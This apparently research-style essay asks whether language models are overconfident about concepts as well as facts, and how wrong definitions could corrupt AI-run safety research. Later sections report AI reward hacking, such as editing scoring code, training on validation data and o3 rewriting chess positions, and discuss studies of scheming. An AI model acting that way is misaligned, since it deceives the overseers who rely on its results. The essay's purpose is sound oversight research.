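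Kominsky and Keil (2014) studied word meanings more directly. They asked adults and children how many differences they could list between the meanings of similar words, then had them list the differences. Both groups overestimated, and young children did so more. Adults were well calibrated on another task about words, so general overconfidence doesn't explain the result. Kominsky and Keil think people underestimate how much they rely on others to settle exactly what a word refers to, a reliance Putnam called the division of linguistic labour.

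People are better at judging whether they know a word at all. *Exploring the effect of lexical inferencing and dictionary consultation*, a 2020 vocabulary study, cites American findings that people's reports of their vocabulary either closely match their actual knowledge or moderately overestimate it. In Kominsky and Keil's experiments, people misjudged their knowledge of finer distinctions, which boundary cases also test.

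Models may not share these illusions, for several reasons. People may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024). Language models have never operated a device such as a zipper, so this explanation may not apply to them. They also learn from text that is full of explanations, whereas people seldom have to explain how a zipper works. Finally, Rozenblit and Keil's participants could use a can opener but not explain it. The models in the potemkin study had the opposite problem, since they could explain a concept but often failed to use it.

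In the human studies, a drop in people's ratings shows that they came to think they understood less, but it doesn't show how often they would have answered correctly.

Models might still acquire the human pattern by imitation. Michael and colleagues suggest that models give round numbers for their confidence because people do, and people may also write with unearned confidence about how things work. Researchers could test this by asking a model to rate its understanding of a concept before and after explaining it, then comparing both ratings with its accuracy on new cases.

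### Arbitrary facts and badly fitted patterns

A theory of why models make things up offers another way to divide errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare writing a true sentence with judging whether a sentence is true. They show that a base model's probabilities can be used to sort sentences into valid and invalid ones, and that for a calibrated base model, roughly,

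error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

Whatever makes true and false sentences hard to tell apart therefore also causes errors in what a model writes. Sometimes the cause is that there is no pattern to learn. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model that has never read the date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training text repeats them often.

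A model can also make errors because it fits a real pattern badly. Early language models chose each word based only on the previous two. Such a model can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" comes too early in the sentence. If both are equally common, it will be wrong half the time, whichever it picks. Counting letters is a modern example, and it is hard because models process text in chunks rather than letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

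Fact questions and concept questions can each involve arbitrary facts or badly fitted patterns, and examples of all four combinations are easy to find.

| | No pattern to learn | A pattern the model may fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fact question | When is a little-known person's birthday? | How many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK"? |
| Concept question | What does "PGGB" stand for? | Is this poem a haiku? |

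The PGGB question comes from the journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer. The question is about a term, but its answer is arbitrary, like a person's birthday. Recognising a haiku requires counting syllables, which is likely to be hard for models for the same reason as counting letters.

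The theory is a better fit for the distinction between stating a definition, which is mostly recall, and applying it to new cases, where reasoning may help as it did with letters.

A badly fitted pattern doesn't have to cause overconfidence. The two-word model does best on its training task by giving "her" and "his" 50% each, which is also how often each is right, so it is calibrated even though it is wrong half the time. Confidence in the wrong rule must therefore have another explanation. One possible explanation is mistakes copied from the training text, which Kalai and colleagues list as a separate cause of error. They also argue that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so training a model to score well teaches it to guess. Both explanations apply to facts and concepts alike, which favours the view that there is only one failing.

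### What a model learns from training on its own accuracy

If factual and conceptual miscalibration are the same failing, teaching a model to recognise its factual errors should help it recognise its conceptual ones. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer tested how far such training carries over. They trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different topics or types of calculation than the training questions.

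At first, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. (The untrained models gave a number in words, while the researchers read the trained models' predictions from their internal activity, so training may not account for the whole improvement.)

The models hadn't always learned what the researchers tried to teach them. On arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions, their predictions followed accuracy. On science and medicine, where the topics were further apart, the predictions followed how concentrated the model's answers were on one option. Yax and colleagues call this output consistency and define it as

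consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where M is the number of options and H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy on that question is 97% if the favoured option is right and 1% if another option is right, but a prediction based on consistency is the same in both cases. In the medical results, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions after training had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong answer.

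When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions also switched to tracking consistency instead of accuracy. The shift was generally greater when the test questions were less like the training questions. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so it may have no internal sign that a consistent answer is wrong.

If a model always takes "calibrated" to mean "accurate", training its confidence on trivia should leave it just as sure of that definition, because the question is unlike the training questions and the model gives the same answer every time. The same should happen with any consistent error about an unfamiliar fact, so this would make concepts a special problem only if models are consistently wrong about them more often than about facts.

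The result also suggests a remedy that might work better for concepts than for isolated facts. If one wrong rule causes a model's errors on many cases, training the model on a few graded cases of that concept might lower its confidence in its answers on the rest. When a model gets a person's birthday wrong, there are few similar questions to train it on.

The experiments used only small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, and none of the questions were chosen to test definitions. The main results are correlations, which don't measure calibration directly.

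### Results that would decide the matter

On present evidence, the difference between errors that a model repeats and errors that vary from one try to the next seems more important than the difference between facts and concepts. Both kinds of error occur with facts and with concepts. Concept questions may simply produce more repeated errors, and three tests could show whether they do.

| Test | If there is one failing | If there are two |
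|---|---|---|
| Match concept and fact questions on accuracy, frequency and format | The model is about equally overconfident on both | It is still more overconfident about concepts |
| Train the model's confidence on facts, then test it on concepts | Calibration improves as much as on equally unfamiliar facts | It improves less |
| Ask several questions about each concept, and about each person or event | Errors cluster to the same extent in both sets | Errors cluster more by concept and follow the same wrong definition |

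The training test needs a second set of facts as a control. Training on trivia might fail to improve calibration about definitions just because definitions are unlike the trivia questions. Researchers could measure how similar each test question is to the nearest training questions, as Yax and colleagues did, and compare questions about concepts with equally dissimilar questions about facts. If calibration improves on those facts but not on the concepts, that would be good evidence that conceptual miscalibration is a separate failing.

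Suppose a model answers four questions on each of 100 concepts and gets 20% wrong. If the errors were independent, it would get three or more wrong on only about three of the concepts. If the errors were fully clustered, with every one coming from a concept the model had completely misunderstood, it would get all four wrong on 20 concepts. Errors would cluster somewhat even without such misunderstandings, because some concepts are harder than others. Researchers should therefore check whether the wrong answers follow from one mistaken definition, as in the example of the strictly dominant strategy. For a fair comparison, several of the fact questions should also depend on the same date, as questions about Lincoln's age at different events depend on his birth date, so that errors on them can cluster too.

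Researchers could test the claim about consistency directly by asking every question ten times and counting how many wrong answers in each matched set stay the same on every try. If each set produced about 230 errors, as many as DeepSeek made in Wu and Xiao's test, and about 40% of them were consistent, a difference of more than nine percentage points between the sets would be unlikely to arise by chance. More errors would be needed if several came from the same concept.

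The tests could also disagree if a model were equally overconfident about matched facts and concepts on average, but repeated its conceptual errors more often. Fact questions would then give a fair estimate of its average overconfidence about concepts, but asking the same question several times would catch a smaller share of its conceptual errors than of its factual ones.

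## Consequences for safety research done with AI

AI systems now design and run many experiments, including some on AI safety. When a model gives the same wrong definition every time, the harm depends on how much other work uses that definition. In a research project, all of the work may use it, because the definition determines what the researchers count.

### What AI does in research now

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. In each of eight tasks, a model received a machine-learning problem, some data and a way to score solutions. It proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system wrote and ran the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

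TasteVal scores the choice of experiments, not definitions, because its designers had already decided what to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to testing definitions in a smaller test on four of the tasks, where they hid the scoring method and the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison disadvantaged the models because the experts could see their scores.

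Both models built their own test data in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly took it from its training data, and scores on that test data often predicted the real scores poorly. Models may therefore be weaker at choosing a measure than at improving one, but the test doesn't show whether they can detect when their measure is bad.

### A wrong definition of reward hacking

Researchers might ask an AI system whether a new training method reduces reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the task doesn't allow. In TasteVal, the most common violation was training on the validation data, which models were supposed to use only to check their progress.

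The system reviews the literature and concludes that reward hacking means tampering with the program that computes the score. The definition sounds right because such tampering is one kind of reward hacking. The system operationalizes it as a model having "edited the scoring code", writes grading instructions to look for such edits, and measures the share of runs that contain one. Here are invented results for 200 runs with each method, assuming that no run broke both rules.

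| | Old method | New method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs that edited the scoring code | 24 | 4 |
| Runs that trained on the validation data | 16 | 38 |
| Measured rate of reward hacking | 12% | 2% |
| Actual rate | 20% | 21% |

The system concludes that the new method nearly eliminates reward hacking. In fact, the method changed how models cheat but not how often.

Most routine checks would support the wrong conclusion. Repeating the experiment would give similar rates, and the difference between 24 and 4 is too large to be chance. Another grader given the same instructions would agree with the first. An expert who looked only at the flagged runs would confirm that they were all reward hacking.

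An experiment can expose the mistake only if its result depends on what the definition leaves out. For example, someone could compare scores on the validation data with scores on separate test data, because models that had trained on the validation data would do suspiciously well on it. Someone could also read a sample of the runs that the grader passed. With the new method, 38 of those 196 runs involved forbidden training, so a random sample of 20 would include at least one such run about 99% of the time. The reader would still have to recognise the forbidden training as reward hacking.

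Researchers can also measure the same thing in two ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different tests of one ability should agree to some degree, which is called convergent validity. But if the AI system wrote both tests from the same wrong definition, the scores would agree and both be wrong. Agreement is better evidence when the definitions come from separate sources.

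### Twenty analyses

Suppose a project contains twenty analyses, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. On average one will be wrong, whether or not the errors are related. But the chance that many are wrong at once depends on whether the analyses share a definition.

| Outcome | Independent errors | One shared definition |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one analysis is wrong | 64% | 5% |
| Ten or more are wrong | about 1 in 88 million | 5% |
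| All twenty are wrong | practically never | 5% |

Real projects fall in between. If the shared definition has a 4% chance of being wrong, and each analysis has a further 1% chance of its own error, there is still about a 4% chance that ten or more analyses will fail.

Asking more copies of the model to confirm the definition doesn't reduce this risk if they all make the same mistake. Suppose a model repeats 41% of its wrong definitions every time, as DeepSeek did with its wrong answers in Wu and Xiao's test, and always repeats its correct ones. Agreement among ten copies would lower a 5% risk to about 2%, and more copies would hardly lower it further. Models from different companies might make more varied mistakes, but they learn from much of the same text.

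Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, apply similar reasoning to safety assessments. They imagine ten AI-written papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, anyone who treats them as independent evidence will be too confident.

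Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of scheming before anyone studies it. Each study always clears a model that isn't scheming, and mistakenly clears a scheming model half the time. If ten independent studies all clear the model, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. But if there is a 5% chance that the studies share a wrong theory, which would lead them to clear any model, the chance of scheming is about 1 in 80.

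Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to catch in AI-written research than in human research, partly because training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss. They also warn that when AI systems design the measures, a flaw in one measure will spread to all the research that uses it. In most fields, later experiments would expose the problem, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model first. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often any of this happens.

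### What counts as scheming

Safety researchers also use some of their central terms in different ways. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that both fields relied too much on anecdotes and didn't establish what would count as evidence.

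Scheming has an established definition, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, but Summerfield and colleagues find that researchers apply it differently. Some count harmful behaviour that a model was told to carry out. Others count it only when the model adopts it to pursue a goal that the instructions only hint at, and still others look for harmful behaviour that nobody prompted or rewarded.

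These differences can greatly change a result. Suppose a study runs 100 scenarios with direct instructions, 100 with hints and 100 with neither, and finds harmful behaviour in 80, 30 and 2 of them respectively. The rate of scheming is 37% if harmful behaviour in all 300 scenarios counts, but 2% if the study considers only the 100 scenarios with neither instructions nor hints.

An operational definition can also be too broad. Summerfield and colleagues discuss a study of models that cheat at chess. The study counted some unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but such moves might simply be bad ones. They accept the study's claim about OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the pieces' positions in 74% of games.

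They also answer several likely objections. One is that researchers worry about future systems and don't believe that current ones scheme. They reply that the papers contradict this, including one titled "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming". Another objection is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous even if it schemes only when told to. They agree that this is a risk but consider it a lesser one, because people can tell an obedient model what to do. This reply is weaker when the person giving the instructions wants to cause harm. Either way, a study needs to report instructed and unprompted behaviour separately.

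Even when researchers state their definition of a term, others may use the term differently. Bowkis and colleagues note that their definition of scheming is compatible with isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 definition covers only models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. An AI system that combined results from studies using each definition could reach a conclusion that neither set of results supports, especially if it settled on one meaning without mentioning the other.

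### How benchmarks define what they measure

The problem extends well beyond scheming. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests of language models at major conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were testing, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so the definition was missing or contested for about 260 of the 445 tests. Tests of alignment, which is whether AI systems act as people intend, often used contested terms such as "harmlessness".

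Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their test measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since the reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. A contested definition isn't necessarily a bad one, but an AI system that learns from these papers will find many tests whose names suggest more agreement about definitions than there is.

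### Is conceptual research harder to check?

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that how well people can automate research depends on how well they can evaluate it. Work that aims to improve a number, such as a model's error rate, is the easiest to judge. Most science is harder to judge, but experiments and proofs help. People have to judge what he calls conceptual research mainly by thinking and arguing about it. His examples include philosophy, forecasts of the distant future and attempts to formalise what an agent is.

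People have a weaker record in conceptual fields, where disagreements often last for generations. Carlsmith therefore worries more about automating conceptual alignment research than about automating empirical work. For example, measuring how often a model edits its scoring code is empirical, while deciding what "scheming" ought to mean is largely conceptual because no experiment can settle it.

Ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking, since someone has to notice when an experiment isn't measuring what the researchers think it is. This doesn't undermine Carlsmith's classification, which is based on how people can check research, not on the thinking that went into it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test its predictions. The need for conceptual thinking is still a practical difficulty,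 though. In the reward-hacking example, several tests could have exposed the mistake, but someone had to suspect it before running them.

Checking an AI reviewer is also easier when it finds a problem than when it doesn't. A person can quickly confirm that a definition omits forbidden training once the reviewer points this out, but if the reviewer finds nothing missing, the person has to search for gaps without its help.

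Carlsmith is hopeful that empirical research can improve the evaluation of conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. The same method would work for definitions. Researchers could put nearly right definitions into real project plans, then measure how many the reviewers miss and how confident they are.

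He also notes that philosophers often agree about which arguments are good even when they disagree about the conclusion. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic built on a similar idea. Models rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. According to Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between the models' ratings and those of experts. METR (2026) included this dataset as one of five tasks when it assessed how Claude Opus 5.5 might affect AI research.

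The full index combines this test with two others, one on decision theory and one on consistency. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, compared with an estimated ceiling of about 91. The consistency test checks whether a model's stated probabilities fit together. For instance, a claim can't be less likely than the same claim combined with another. A model that always uses the same wrong definition could pass, because the test doesn't measure how often the model is right.

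Judging research proposals seems harder for models. Anthropic tested this with TASTE (unrelated to TasteVal), in which models choose between two proposals for empirical safety research. Claude Fable 5 matched experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Human agreement was an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%.

Training can improve a model's judgement, but *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that most of the gain came from recognising poor critiques, many of them written by models. Such training may therefore help less with judging a nearly right definition, which can be well written and supported by a good source.

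### How people respond to confident answers

People who review AI-written research may trust a wrong definition more if the model sounds sure. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though those answers were no more accurate.

An AI's expressions of doubt can help its users avoid errors. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Researchers get no such warning when a model gives a wrong definition with 98% confidence. The experiment did not test definitions, however, and safety researchers may be more sceptical than the participants.

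Useful confidence would also help reviewers decide what to check. Suppose an AI-written plan contains 40 definitions, two of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check five. If the model gives all 40 the same confidence, the reviewer can only choose at random, with a 24% chance of finding at least one error. If the two wrong definitions have the lowest confidence, the reviewer can find both by checking the five with the lowest confidence.

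### Why the risk may be small

Current models can search for definitions instead of relying on memory, which should prevent most mistakes about terms with an official or widely accepted meaning. DeepSeek, for example, made few mistakes in Wu and Xiao's test once it had the right definitions. Models are also getting better at conceptual reasoning. Cooper and colleagues found that scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off.

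Human researchers make definitional mistakes too. The benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed date from a period when people did most of the research, so AI systems might use terms more carefully than the people they replace. Readers can also object to a paper's definitions if the paper states them.

These are good reasons to expect few mistakes about terms such as "p-value". They apply less to familiar words with special meanings, because a model that is already confident has little reason to look them up. Searching also doesn't settle what a disputed term means, since a model that looks up "scheming" will find several definitions and still has to choose one. The risk is therefore probably small for most terms in a project, and largest for the disputed terms that the project's conclusions depend on.

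### A checking procedure

Researchers need to check only the few terms that determine what their project counts. The table gives rough estimates of the time needed to check one such term and shows what each step could reveal in the reward-hacking example.

| Step | Person-hours | What it could reveal |
|---|---:|---|
| Write a glossary entry with a source | 1 | The source also counts forbidden training |
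| Ask whether the term is established and has rival definitions | 0.5 | Other papers use a broader definition |
| Test boundary cases | 1.5 | The grader passes a run that trained on the validation data |
| Recompute one figure by hand | 1 | The true rate is 21%, not 2% |

A person should write the glossary entry before the experiments begin. It should include the exact definition, its source and date, and anything it leaves out. Bean and colleagues recommend much the same in their checklist for new benchmarks, and add that researchers should measure separate parts of a concept separately. For METR's time horizon, for example, the entry must include the 50% success rate. All later prompts and grading instructions should use the same wording so that the definition doesn't change. A mistake in the glossary will therefore affect all the later work, which is why the other steps matter.

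Researchers should ask the model about rival definitions in a new conversation, without the glossary. As with invented terms, they should first ask whether the term has an established meaning, then open the sources the model gives. If the definitions differ in ways that could change the result, they should report a figure for each.

Two people should label the boundary cases independently before they see the AI grader's answers. Six cases may be enough. If the grader's wrong definition misclassifies a third of possible cases, there is about a 9% chance that none of six randomly chosen cases would reveal the problem. Cases written so that the rival definitions give different labels should reveal it more often. If the two people disagree with each other, the definition probably needs more work.

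To recompute a figure, someone has to start from the original runs, not the AI system's summary. In TasteVal, an AI auditor looked for reward hacking, and Jaffe and Sherburn manually confirmed every case it flagged. That removes false alarms, but to find missed cases, someone also has to read some of the runs that passed. An hour should be enough for a small sample if the runs are short.

The four steps take about four hours. Jaffe and Sherburn put their experts' pay at $119 an hour and the average cost of an Opus 5.5 run at $282, so the check costs $476, or about 8% of the cost of twenty runs. If a wrong definition only wasted the runs, the check wouldn't be worth the money, since a 5% chance of losing $5,640 is an expected loss of $282. Even a check that caught every error would pay for itself only if a mistake cost more than about $9,500. A mistaken decision to release an unsafe model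 would almost certainly cost more than that.
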